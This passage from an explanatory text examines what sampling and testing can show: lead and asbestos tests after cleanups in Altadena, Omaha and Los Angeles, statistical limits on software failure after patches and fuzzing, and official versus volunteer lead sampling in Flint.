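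The 96% also doesn't measure how many homes exceeded a limit. "Positive" seems to mean that a laboratory detected some lead, because the group itself called only about six in ten of the homes uninhabitable, and that figure includes asbestos. The group recorded only the highest reading for each home. The soil in the example above would count as 3,000 by this rule and as 129 by EPA's.

About 50 households volunteered reports from after a cleanup, and the people who pay for another test may be those who suspect that the cleaning failed. Asbestos was found in 19% of the homes tested before remediation and 36% of those tested afterwards. Cleaning can spread asbestos, but this comparison of volunteered results is weak evidence that it did, because only about a fifth of the cases were the same homes before and after, the laboratories used methods of different sensitivity, and the second figure comes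 from 25 homes.

The survey gives a reason to worry about indoor dust. The average lead reading on floors was 296 micrograms per square foot, against a federal action level of 5. A few very high readings probably account for much of that average, since the standard deviation was more than three times the average. These readings don't conflict with EPA's results, because EPA didn't test inside houses.

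### Cleaned yards in Omaha

A smelter and other factories spread lead dust over east Omaha for more than a century. Since 1999, the EPA has spent $273 million replacing soil in nearly 14,000 yards there. It tested nearly every yard, dividing each into as many as five sections, and replaced a section's soil only if its lead level averaged above 400 parts per million (mg/kg).

In August 2026, Flatwater Free Press' *The EPA heralds its Omaha cleanup as a success* reported new soil tests that the newspaper ran with ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Lead was still above 400 parts per million in one in ten of the 150 cleaned yards they tested, compared with one in twenty of the 241 yards in the same area that EPA had never cleaned. EPA had chosen the cleaned yards for their high lead levels, so the difference doesn't show that cleaning made yards worse.

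The cleaned yards may have failed because contractors left lead behind. They replaced soil only in sections with a high average, so a yard marked "remediated" on the city's website could still contain a section at 390, or a hot spot in a section that passed. Some of the never-cleaned yards that now exceed 400 may have tested low the first time by chance and then higher the second time. This is also regression to the mean, which makes yards that first tested high by chance tend to test lower the second time.

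Lead may also have spread to the cleaned yards from nearby properties. Nearly all the cleaned yards that tested above 400 were within 100 yards of an uncleaned property that had originally tested above the threshold, and a third had two such neighbours. Gabriel Filippelli, who studies lead at Indiana University, told the reporters that wind can carry lead dust from one yard to another. EPA replied that this was unlikely to push a cleaned yard back over the threshold.

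The pattern among neighbours may point to recontamination, but the published results don't show how many of the cleaned yards that passed also had an uncleaned neighbour within 100 yards. If nearly all of them did, the pattern would be no evidence of recontamination. That is possible because a circle with that radius covers about 6.5 acres, which can hold dozens of city homes.

The yards were a self-selected sample. According to ProPublica, the reporters knocked on doors, put up flyers, visited a health centre and posted a form online to invite residents to sign up for a free test. Gardeners and parents worried about lead may have been more likely to respond, and people who trusted the cleanup less likely. It isn't clear which group has more lead in its soil. Multiplying one in ten by 14,000 would give 1,400 contaminated yards, but we can't justify a confidence interval for that estimate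 as we could for Altadena, where EPA chose lots at random.

The reporters usually took one scoop from the middle of the yard, and EPA objected that a single area "can be strongly biased high or low" compared with a composite sample. When most yards are below the limit, the extra variation in single scoops will usually put more yards wrongly above it than wrongly below it, which would make the one-in-ten estimate too high. In the few yards where the reporters took several samples, they counted only the highest. But they avoided the strip beside the house, which often holds the most lead, and several experts they consulted thought the method would probably underestimate contamination.

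Officials have checked one of the reporters' results. Mary Royers' yard tested at more than 1.5 times the cleanup threshold two decades after EPA had cleaned it. A city employee retested it and found even more lead, and the city agreed to clean it again. EPA and the city have refused to retest or clean the yards of some other residents who came forward, so we can infer little from this one confirmation about how often the reporters were right. EPA has since promised to investigate the findings with the city.

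EPA has little data of its own on soil after the cleanup in Omaha. In its five-year reviews there, it mainly checks whether grass still covers the new soil, and it does not test a representative sample of yards. In 2024 EPA tested 32 sites where houses had been demolished, and 6 of them (19%) exceeded the cleanup level. Demolition disturbs the soil, so these sites may be more contaminated than most. In its review, EPA called the remedy "generally protective" and asked for more data.

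### When the developer does the sampling

In the United States, the company that wants to build on a contaminated site often arranges the testing. Shrader-Frechette and Biondo (2021), in *Data-Quality Assessment Signals Toxic-Site Safety Threats and Environmental Injustices*, audited such sampling at four sites in Los Angeles County, all handled by the developer CBRE/Trammell Crow. The main danger was solvent vapour, including the carcinogen trichloroethylene, which can rise through the soil into buildings.

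The audit checked the developer's sampling against ten questions from government guidance, such as whether the samples were recent, whether they came from near the sources of contamination and whether they covered the full extent of the vapour. The sampling at all four sites failed on most of these questions. No site had a full survey of the gas in the soil, or samples placed at random or on a grid. At the ten-acre site in Monrovia, the developer took 21 samples, all at one depth and from one small area. In 2017, it submitted measurements from 2007 for a site in Pasadena.

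In Pasadena, the testers stopped sampling halfway down to the groundwater, although one sampling point had carbon tetrachloride at about 300,000 times their own screening level. In Boyle Heights, regulators approved the site's closure while solvent levels were rising in 24 of its 44 monitoring wells.

Shrader-Frechette and Biondo call their audit preliminary and qualitative. They concluded that the developer underestimated the health risk, but they did not estimate by how much, because they worked from public documents and took no measurements. They audited four sites, all from one company and selected for especially dangerous contamination, so their results can't give a failure rate for the industry. They argue that the largest developer, working under California's strict rules, should represent the best case, but they did not audit other developers to test this. They also did not audit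 comparable sites where a public agency chose the sampling points, so they can't tell how much of the poor sampling was due to the developer's interest in a clean result.

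## What can be concluded when tests after a patch find nothing?

EPA tested 100 cleaned lots in Altadena, but a developer can run millions of tests on a patched program overnight, and often all of them pass. Zero failures puts an upper limit on the risk, provided the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

### The 3/n rule

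Suppose that each use of a program fails with probability p, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix that users will supply. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that limit still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The tester would need 30 million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

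The 95% refers to the testing procedure. If the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such test series will find no failures. The 95% is not the probability that this program has a failure rate below that limit, because that probability also depends on how reliable such programs usually are.

The rule also assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they detect only a fraction d of failures, the limit rises to 3/(dn). With d = 0.3, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000. Böhme (2018) warns in *Assurance in Software Testing* that an automated test can trigger a security flaw without detecting it. A crash is easy to detect, but an input that gives an ordinary user administrator rights may produce no visible error.

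### Rerunning the input that failed

Developers usually start by rerunning the input that exposed the fault. For example, a program might crash on any file name longer than 255 characters, and a user might report a crash with a 300-character name. If the developer patches the program to reject names of 300 characters or more, the reported name no longer causes a crash, but names of 256 to 299 characters still do. Running the reported input 3,000 times provides no further evidence, because the program does the same thing each time. Under the 3/n rule, those runs count as one test, and that test isn't random because the developer wrote the patch with that input in mind.

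Repeating a test helps if the program behaves differently from run to run, for example because of timing. If an input used to cause a crash one time in ten, a single rerun would pass 90% of the time even if the patch did nothing. The developer needs 29 passing reruns, with no crashes, to be 95% confident that the crash rate has fallen below one in ten, and that result applies only to the input tested.

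The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that testers have little justification for extrapolating from tested to untested cases. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because nearby points behave alike, but a program can behave differently on two inputs that are nearly the same. This is a good argument against trusting a rerun, but not against the 3/n rule, which relies on random selection and doesn't assume that similar inputs behave alike. Böhme similarly replies that statisticians now have methods that don't require such continuity.

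### Clean runs from before the patch

A program may have passed thousands of tests before the failure that led to the patch. Counting those tests as evidence for the patched program assumes that it is at least as reliable as the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can be confident of that. One proposal for safety-critical software is therefore to treat the patched program as new and require it to pass the whole original test from the beginning.

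Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997) that restarting the test count from zero after a failure is not always the cautious choice. Doing so discards the earlier clean runs, but also the failure, which is evidence that the program is unreliable. They proposed Bayesian rules instead, which use the test results to update a stated belief about the failure rate.

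Suppose the developers must show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is no more than 1 in 1,000, and assume pessimistically that the patch did nothing. The tests before and after the patch then all count as tests of one program that has failed once. With one failure in N tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 4.74/N, so the developers need 4,740 tests in total. If the failure came on the 100th test, they need 4,640 more tests without a failure, so 3,000 would be too few. If it came on the 4,000th, they need only 740 more.

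But 740 tests would be too few to rule out a new fault that the patch introduced. A cautious developer could require both 4,740 tests in total and 3,000 tests without a failure since the patch.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a tool called a fuzzer generates many inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

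In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed methods from ecology to give such decisions a statistical basis. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest see some species many times and others once, and miss many entirely. In fuzzing, each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and what the program does with that input, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the insect's species.

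The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows something not seen before. Suppose each test shows species i with probability pᵢ. The next test will reveal that species for the first time if the first n tests all missed it and the next one does not. Adding this up over all species gives the average discovery probability after n tests:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Now let f₁ be the number of singletons, meaning species seen exactly once so far. A given species can turn up in any one of the n tests and be absent from the other n − 1, so the expected number of singletons is

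E[f₁] = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average discovery probability after n − 1 tests. After many tests, one more makes almost no difference, so

discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It works because any test that found a singleton species would have been a discovery to someone who had seen only the other tests, and f₁ of the n tests found singletons.

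Unlike the removal estimate for fish, this estimate does not require all species to be equally common. This is because it estimates the chance that the next test finds an unseen species, which is easier to estimate than the number of species. A million extremely rare unseen species would greatly increase the number of species but add very little to that chance.

If no test has failed so far, a failure would be something new, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next test fails. When tests are independent, this limit is usually looser than the one from the 3/n rule, because f₁ is usually well above 3. But it also shows how much of the program's behaviour is still unexplored, and testers can use it to predict what further testing would achieve.

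### Tests that show many species at once

One test can run hundreds of pieces of code, and each piece may count as a species. Dividing singletons by tests then estimates the average number of new pieces per test, which isn't a probability because it can be greater than 1.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely taken branch that leads through about 1,000 pieces of code. After 99 tests there are 4 singletons, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test takes the rare branch, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton. After the 100th test there are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

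They compared the two methods on eight widely used programs. To measure the true discovery probability, they ran the fuzzer for the same number of additional tests and counted how many of these reached new code. The table gives results from one run each on the font library FreeType and the image library libpng. Each method's count is a prediction of the number in the last column.

| Program and time | Singletons (Good–Turing) | Tests with a singleton (new method) | Later tests that reached new code |
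|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| FreeType, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| libpng, 1 minute | 59 | 44 | 27 |
| libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Across the eight programs, the new method's error was typically about a fifth of Good–Turing's. The method helped less with libpng, where each test reached fewer pieces of code and few singletons occurred together.

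An estimate that is too high is safe but wastes time. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. A tester using the new method would have stopped after about 7 minutes, while one using Good–Turing would have stopped after nearly 6 hours.

Even an accurate discovery probability is a loose upper limit on the chance of a failure, because most newly reached code contains no bug. Lee and Böhme measured how much each method overestimated the chance of finding a new crash in four programs where fuzzing had found a handful. On average, the new method overestimated it by a factor of about 40 to 350, depending on the program, and Good–Turing by a factor of about 120 to 3,600.

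### Adaptive bias

These results come from blackbox fuzzing, in which the fuzzer generates inputs the same way throughout. Most modern tools are greybox fuzzers, which track the code that each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and alters it to make later inputs. Adaptive bias is the error that arises when a testing tool changes what it samples in response to what it has found.

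Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular characters. A fuzzer runs a million tests, nearly all of which the program rejects immediately, and finds 10 singletons, or pieces of code reached by exactly one test. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reaches new code is therefore 10 in a million. Then one input happens to begin with the right characters. The fuzzer saves it and starts altering the rest of the file, and 20 of the next 100 tests each reach a different piece of new code.

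The chance of a discovery is now about 1 in 5. But there are still only 30 singletons in about a million tests, so the estimate is 30 in a million, too low by a factor of nearly 7,000. Almost all of the tests in the estimate are early ones, and only the latest 100 reflect how the fuzzer now works. The 3/n rule fails for the same reason, since a million rejected files provide no evidence about the code that handles accepted ones.

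In *STADS*, Böhme tried Good–Turing on six programs with AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer, and found reasonably small errors. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that blackbox estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox fuzzing. They also concluded that an engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

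One proposed replacement, the Reset estimator, counts singletons only from the tests since a recent input was saved. The other, the Mean Local estimator, makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for the tests derived from each saved input, then averages these estimates, weighted by how likely the fuzzer is to choose each input next.

Lee and Böhme retested the Reset and Mean Local estimates on eight programs. The Reset estimate was too low by an average factor of about 2,600, and the Mean Local estimate was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting the tests that contain a singleton, rather than the singletons themselves, reduced the Mean Local error to a factor of about 33. This improved version was off by a factor of about 2 for SQLite but about 600 for the compression library zlib. One cause of the error is that the fuzzer keeps saving inputs it has not yet altered, and the estimator assigns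 each of these a high default value.

Reset's poor result may come from its formula rather than the idea behind it. As Lee and Böhme write the formula, it divides the number of recent singletons by the number of all tests since the start, which alone would make the estimate too low. Between Reset and Mean Local, Mean Local is still the better choice, because an estimate that is too high leads a tester to stop late rather than early.

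### Checking predictions against what happened later

Testers can also check an estimator by making a prediction partway through a run and comparing it with what happens in the rest of the run. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, using week-long runs on five programs, each repeated 30 times. They predicted how fast the fuzzer would be finding new code at a later time.

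Their method reduces adaptive bias by taking a short stretch of the run, during which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffling the order of the tests in it. The shuffled tests resemble a blackbox run, so the standard estimators apply. They repeated this for many stretches and extended the trend by fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales. For four of the five programs, they report errors at least ten times smaller than those of an existing method from ecology, which usually underestimated the rate.

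The new predictions could still lead a tester to stop too soon. For FreeType, at the time the new method predicted the rate would fall to a chosen target, the actual rate was typically still 72% above that target, compared with 149% for the older method.

In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimators, including Chao's, of how much code a fuzzer would reach if it ran forever. The first of their three evaluations used five small programs, each with at most 228 blocks of code. They ran the fuzzer until running ten times as many tests reached no new code. After an early period of large errors, six of the seven estimators were on average no more than 15% too high.

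Then they tried six real programs whose true totals nobody knows. After one day on the video program FFmpeg, the fuzzer had reached an average of 15,296 blocks, and the seven estimates of the final total ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. By the end of the week it had reached 22,555. For the image converter gif2png, all seven estimates after a day were 486 blocks, the number already reached, which would mean nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer found another 20 by the end of the week.

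In the third test, they treated the code found in a week as if it were all there was to find, and simulated tests that reached each block with a fixed probability. This gave them a known total and removed adaptive bias. The estimates eventually came within 3% of the total but were badly wrong early in the simulated runs, so adaptive bias can't be the only reason the estimators failed on real programs. Tests very rarely reach most of the code left to find, and early tests contain little information about it.

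One proposed rule is to stop testing when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that adaptive bias is then small and there are no more unseen species than species seen once. If a program has 1,000 equally common species, the two counts become equal at about 271 each, and about 135 species remain unseen. If the program also has 1,000 species that are a million times rarer, the two counts hardly change, so the tester would stop at the same point with about 1,135 species unseen.

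Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, acknowledge that such programs are possible and plan to test whether the rule works in practice. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the results are known. They will run the same fuzzer with and without feedback on real programs and check whether the two estimates agree when the rule is met. They will also generate ten artificial programs in which every piece of code is reachable, so they know the true total. Until they report results, little evidence supports the rule.

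### Planting artificial faults

Mutation analysis evaluates the tests rather than the program. Testers add a small fault to each of many copies of the program, such as changing a "less than" sign to "greater than or equal to", and count how many of these faults their tests detect. Biologists did much the same when they put marked fish in a stream and counted how many they caught.

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, planted 141,278 faults in seven programs and tried to find them with four popular fuzzers. The best, AFL++, ran the altered code for 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of all the faults. Adding a tool that recognises memory errors raised the overall detection rate only to 9.1%. Most of the undetected faults they examined by hand changed the program's behaviour, but few would have made it crash.

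If real faults were as hard to detect as the planted ones, a clean result would be weak evidence. A program with 32 faults, each with an independent 8.8% chance of detection, would still pass about 5% of the time. The 8.8% is somewhat too low, because some planted changes don't affect the program's behaviour and no test could detect them. Earlier studies estimated that 10% to 23% of planted changes are of this kind. Excluding 23% would raise the detection rate to about 11%.

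Researchers disagree about whether planted faults resemble real ones. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, argue that planted faults are a better standard for judging fuzzers than collections of known bugs. Somebody was able to find each known bug, so a fuzzer that does well on them may only be good at finding the kinds of bug people already know how to find. Developers also use fuzzers such as AFL before release, which removes the bugs AFL finds easily and makes it look worse on the bugs that remain. Mutation analysis avoids both of these selection biases by planting every possible fault of a given type throughout the program.

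The argument that these small planted faults can stand in for real ones rests on two hypotheses. The first is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so real faults are small departures from correct code. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests able to detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. Görz and colleagues report that 71 of 100 recent security flaws were coupled to one of their planted faults. That supports the method, but the other 29 were not coupled, and the sample contains only flaws that somebody had already found.

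Görz and colleagues claim that the number of undetected planted faults closely tracks the number of real defects left in a program. At most, this helps to rank programs or sets of tests. It doesn't give a failure rate, because a planted fault counts the same whether users would trigger it every hour or once in 5,000 years, and Adams's IBM data show that real faults differ greatly in how often users trigger them. To estimate a failure rate, a tester still has to sample inputs as users would supply them.

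### Incomplete patches

Unlike ordinary users, attackers can use a patch to learn where the fault was and look for inputs that get round the fix. A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown security flaws, reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the whole of 2022, Google counted 41 zero-days, of which 17 were variants of previously reported flaws.

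One of the incomplete patches was for a flaw in a Windows printing component. The flaw let attackers choose the memory addresses the component copied data from and to. Microsoft replaced the addresses with offsets, which are distances from a fixed starting point, but attackers could still choose the offsets. The original attack no longer worked as written, so a developer who reran only that attack could have concluded that the flaw was gone.

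Google's counts don't show how many patches are incomplete. They cover only detected attacks, and attackers may prefer variants because a known flaw gives them a head start. If vendors issued 10,000 security patches in a year and attackers exploited variants of 10 of them, half of all zero-days could be variants even though attackers had bypassed only 0.1% of the patches. The share of patches with a remaining hole could be much higher, because attackers may not have looked for some holes or may have used them undetected. To estimate that share, researchers would have to pick patches at random and try to break each one.

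## What did official and volunteer water samples show in Flint?

In early 2016, after a fix to the water system in Flint, Michigan, lead levels fell in the state's samples but rose in the samples that residents volunteered over the same months.

Flint used treated Lake Huron water from Detroit until April 2014, when it switched to the Flint River to save money and stopped adding orthophosphate, a chemical that limits corrosion. The water then took up lead from service lines (the pipes that connect homes to the water main) and from solder and brass inside homes.

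Official tests missed the lead contamination for more than a year. Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule, a city samples homes at high risk and must act if more than a tenth of the samples exceed 15 micrograms of lead per litre (µg/L). At least half the samples must come from homes with lead service lines. Flint did not meet this requirement, according to *Lead release to potable water during the Flint, Michigan water crisis* (Roy, Tang and Edwards, 2019). Residents also ran their taps the evening before sampling, which flushed out some of the lead. They used bottles with narrow necks, which people tend to fill slowly, and a slower flow washes less loose lead out of the pipes.

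In August 2015, residents and Virginia Tech researchers tested the water in 268 homes for lead. Judging by their results, the 90th-percentile lead level in a properly chosen set of homes would have been about 32 µg/L, twice the limit. Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015 and tripled the usual dose of orthophosphate that December.

### Two programmes and two trends

The state then set up "sentinel" sites to gather "scientifically sound data needed to determine the safety of the water", according to the State of Michigan's *Sentinel / Lead and Copper Rule (LCR) sampling*. In the first phase, which lasted two months from February 2016, technical teams trained residents of 739 homes to take samples, and most did so every two weeks. During the same period, anyone in Flint could pick up a free kit, fill a bottle at home and send it in.

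State officials cited the sentinel results as evidence of steady improvement. In April 2016, Governor Rick Snyder tweeted a graph of them and deleted the tweet within a day. The points on the graph did not match the numbers on its vertical axis, as Chojnacki, Shi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Data Science Approach to Understanding Residential Water Contamination in Flint*.

Pierre Goovaerts (2017), in *The drinking water contamination crisis in Flint*, compared the two programmes using nearly 25,000 samples collected from more than 10,000 homes in the 11 months after the return to Detroit's water. Sentinel samples exceeded each threshold he tried between 10 and 50 µg/L less often than volunteer samples did. After he adjusted for differences in housing, the odds of exceeding 15 µg/L were 1.48 times as high for volunteer samples as for sentinel samples, and the odds of exceeding 50 µg/L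 were 2.06 times as high.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of sentinel samples exceeded 15 µg/L, an odds ratio of 1.48 would mean that about 14% of volunteer samples from similar homes did. If 2% of sentinel samples exceeded 50 µg/L, about 4% of volunteer samples would.

According to Chojnacki and colleagues, the state chose many sentinel homes because they seemed especially likely to have lead in their water. That makes it surprising that the sentinel homes had lower readings than the volunteers' homes.

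### Which homes were in each sample?

In *Monitoring the aftermath of Flint drinking water contamination crisis* (2017), Goovaerts tested whether the choice of homes could explain the difference between the official and volunteer samples. The volunteers' homes matched Flint's housing fairly well in age and in the share with lead service lines. But volunteers with high readings were more likely to test again, so their homes counted more than once.

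The sentinel homes were less representative. Most of those with lead lines were built between 1935 and 1950 and were in less poor areas. Some of this clustering is expected, because lead lines in Flint were most common in houses built around the Second World War. But two of the poorest wards had no sentinel home with a lead line, and in one of those wards the share of children with elevated blood lead had tripled after the switch to river water.

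Correcting for these differences narrowed the gap between the programmes, but the two trends still ran in opposite directions. The differences in housing records between the two sets of homes therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

Chojnacki and colleagues found that 10,998 of 32,741 occupied homes had volunteered at least one water sample. Measures of property value best predicted which homes took part. The median building value was $32,891 for homes that sent no sample, $36,294 for those that sent one and $40,541 for those that sent two or more.

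They then gave more weight to samples from homes that were unlikely to volunteer. This slightly raised the 90th percentile in some months, so the volunteer data had probably understated it a little. Chojnacki and colleagues attribute the increase to missing samples from old houses, but they also found that residents of old houses were no less likely than others to send samples. Missing samples from poorer homes are a more likely explanation, since cheaper property was also associated with higher lead risk.

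The Flint data therefore only weakly support the claim that volunteered data understate hazard. The volunteer samples missed poorer homes, which lowered the estimate slightly, but people with high readings tested again, which raised it. Neither programme gives the true citywide figure, so we can't tell which effect was larger. The clearest underestimate in Flint came from officials, who before October 2015 sampled too few homes with lead pipes and used a procedure that lowered the readings.

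The more controlled sample in the 2016 comparison also drew on volunteers. The state recruited its first sentinel homes from about 1,950 households that had volunteered during door-to-door water deliveries. Some households later dropped out, and others asked to join.

### Why might the trends have differed?

Repeat testing could have produced a rising trend by itself. Suppose 100 new homes send samples each month, 10 of them with high readings, and the water does not change. In the second month, the 10 homes that had high readings in the first month also test again, and 5 get another high reading. The share of high readings then rises from 10% (10 of 100) to 13.6% (15 of 110). Weighting homes by age and pipe material would not remove this effect. Analysts could check for it by keeping only the first sample from each home.

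The kit samples may also have contained water from a different part of the plumbing than the trained residents' samples. Both groups were supposed to fill a bottle first thing in the morning, before anyone had used water. If someone flushes a toilet first, the bottle may contain water that sat overnight in another part of the plumbing.

EPA's *Sequential Sampling* (2017) describes tests in which the agency filled one bottle after another at Flint kitchen taps until the water came from the main. In one home in July 2016, the first one-litre bottle contained 4.9 µg/L of lead, the eighth 13.4 and the last about 3. Using a few litres before sampling there could have more than doubled the reading, and taking a long shower first could have lowered it. Poor technique can therefore explain a gap in either direction.

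Loose particles of lead add more variation. In another home, one bottle contained 260 µg/L in February 2016 and the corresponding bottle in July contained 0.5 µg/L. Faster water dislodges more particles, so the testers in *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* (Mantha, Tang and colleagues, 2020) ran the kitchen tap at 2 to 3 litres a minute to estimate what people might drink, and an outdoor tap at 12 to 13 litres a minute to look for loose deposits. If volunteers opened their taps wider than the sentinel residents did, they would have collected more particles, which would fit the larger gap at 50 µg/L than at 15 µg/L.

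Some samples were clearly wrong. *Efficacy of corrosion control and pipe replacement in reducing citywide lead exposure* (Roy and Edwards, 2020) mentions a home where lead fishing sinkers in the plumbing produced readings above 12,000 µg/L. One such sample can distort an average but barely changes the 90th percentile or the share of samples above a limit.

The state could have tested the effect of technique directly, at little cost, by asking the trained sentinel residents to use an ordinary kit, with only its printed instructions, on some mornings. Any consistent difference between the two kinds of sample from the same home would have come from the procedure.

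A flushing campaign is another possible cause, though it can't explain the opposite trends during the first sentinel phase, which ended before the campaign began. In May 2016, Flint asked residents to run their bathtub and kitchen taps for five minutes a day for two weeks to wash out loose lead (Rockey, Shen et al., 2021). If sentinel residents followed this advice more often than others, their readings would have fallen faster.

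Ordinary differences in household water use could have affected earlier results. One home that EPA sampled had stood empty for nearly two years. Its highest reading was 24 µg/L in July 2016 and 103 µg/L in November, soon after people moved in. A record of each household's water use would help test this explanation.

Finally, people may have volunteered because of something the housing records don't include, such as discoloured water. The data would then be missing not at random, and adjusting for age, pipes or poverty would not correct the estimate. To find out, the state would have had to pick occupied homes at random and send a technician to sample them. If technician-collected samples had lower readings in the random homes than in volunteers' homes of the same type, self-selection would be the likely cause.

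More than one of these explanations may be true, and random variation makes all of them harder to test. Chojnacki and colleagues found that the correlation between the first and second readings from the same home, on a logarithmic scale, was only 0.465 for volunteer homes and 0.522 for sentinel homes. Regression to the mean alone would therefore bring a home with a very high first reading about halfway back to the average.

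The disagreement also didn't last as long as it may sound. In the volunteer data, with or without the reweighting, lead peaked around May 2016 and then fell over the rest of the year. Virginia Tech's team avoided some of the problems with the mix of homes by resampling the same homes with the same procedure. The median reading in homes with lead service lines fell from 9.9 µg/L in August 2015 to 2.3 µg/L in November 2016. The number of homes taking part fell from 268 to 164 over that time, so dropouts could explain some of the decline in lead, but probably not most of it.

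### Lead in sewage sludge

Most of Flint's tap water ends up at one sewage plant. Roy and colleagues realised that the plant's routine monthly sludge tests, which began before the crisis, could show how much lead the whole city's plumbing was releasing. The sludge is in effect a composite sample of the city, so the measurement doesn't depend on which residents volunteer or which homes officials choose.

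They multiplied the concentration of lead in the sludge by the amount of sludge to get the mass of lead for each month. They then compared this mass with Virginia Tech's five rounds of home tests between August 2015 and August 2017, and fitted a straight line:

lead in sludge (kg per month) = 0.483 × 90th percentile in tap water (µg/L) + 1.79

For example, a 90th percentile of 10 µg/L corresponds to about 6.6 kg of lead a month. The 1.79 kg would be lead from sources other than plumbing. The line fits well (R² = 0.86), but it is based on only five points, so the 95% interval for the underlying correlation is about 0.25 to 0.995. The home tests also came from people who had agreed to take part, which can bias the slope but not the trend in the sludge itself.

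The method assumes that changes in the lead come mainly from the plumbing. Less than 5% of Flint's wastewater comes from industry, and storm drains don't feed into the sewers. Copper, zinc, nickel and cadmium, which also come from plumbing, rose and fell with the lead. The method also assumes that the plant captures a steady share of the lead, which studies elsewhere put at about 87%, and that the lead takes about a month to get from the tap to the sludge sample. If people used less water, the mass of lead could fall even if each litre contained as much as before.

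The amount of sludge more than doubled just after the switch to river water, and nobody has identified why. If the extra sludge brought lead with it, pipes were not the only source of the sharp peak in lead in the summer of 2014.

During the crisis, the plant measured 184 kg of lead in its sludge, 14% more than in a comparable period before, so the extra lead was about 23 kg. An earlier estimate of the lead lost from each service line implied about 188 kg of extra lead. Roy and colleagues compare that estimate with the 184 kg total as another check, but the check is weaker than it looks because the total includes lead that would have been in the sludge without the crisis.

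The sludge contained an average of 9.3 kg of lead a month before the crisis, 10.2 kg during it and 6.9 kg in 2016 and 2017. By the first half of 2019 the average was 5 kg, according to Roy and Edwards. This long-term decline supports the official claim that lead fell after the return to Detroit's water. The monthly figures vary too much to settle which programme was right about early 2016. In the first half of 2019 alone, they ranged from 1.2 to 8.5 kg.

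Like any composite sample, the sludge can't show whether the lead came from many homes or only a few.

### When homes with new pipes leave the sample

Flint began replacing lead and galvanized iron service lines in March 2016 and had replaced about 80% of them by early 2020. Each replacement raised the question of whether to keep sampling that home.

EPA excluded homes from its 2016 analysis once their lead lines were gone, because it was testing whether the orthophosphate was working and lead in those homes could also fall because of the new pipe. The rate among the remaining homes therefore doesn't measure the residual risk across all the homes that once had lead pipes.

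Suppose a sample contains 100 homes with lead pipes, of which 20 exceed the limit. The city replaces the pipes in 50 of the 100, chosen at random, and the share of those homes over the limit falls to 5%. Among homes that never had lead pipes, the share is 2%. The water treatment has no effect. The table shows the results of three ways of sampling.

| Homes sampled afterwards | Share above the limit | What the figure measures |
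|---|---|---|
| The 50 that still have lead pipes | 20% | Whether the treatment has helped |
| All 100 original homes | 12.5% | The risk that remains in them |
| The 50 that still have lead pipes and 50 that never had them | 11% | Neither |

The third way makes it look as if the treatment had nearly halved the problem. Flint had this difficulty in late 2019, when officials had trouble finding enough homes with confirmed lead lines for the compliance tests, Roy and Edwards report. The first way can also mislead if the city doesn't choose at random which pipes to replace. If it had replaced the pipes at 15 of the 20 worst homes first, only 5 of the remaining 50 homes would exceed the limit, and the rate would fall from 20% to 10% although the treatment had done nothing.

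Dropping low-risk homes from a sample raises the average lead reading, which can hide a decline. From June 2016 the state sampled fewer than 200 sentinel homes, concentrating on those at highest risk. In homes without lead pipes, the simple average of sentinel readings showed no decline over the year, but lead did fall among homes with at least six readings.

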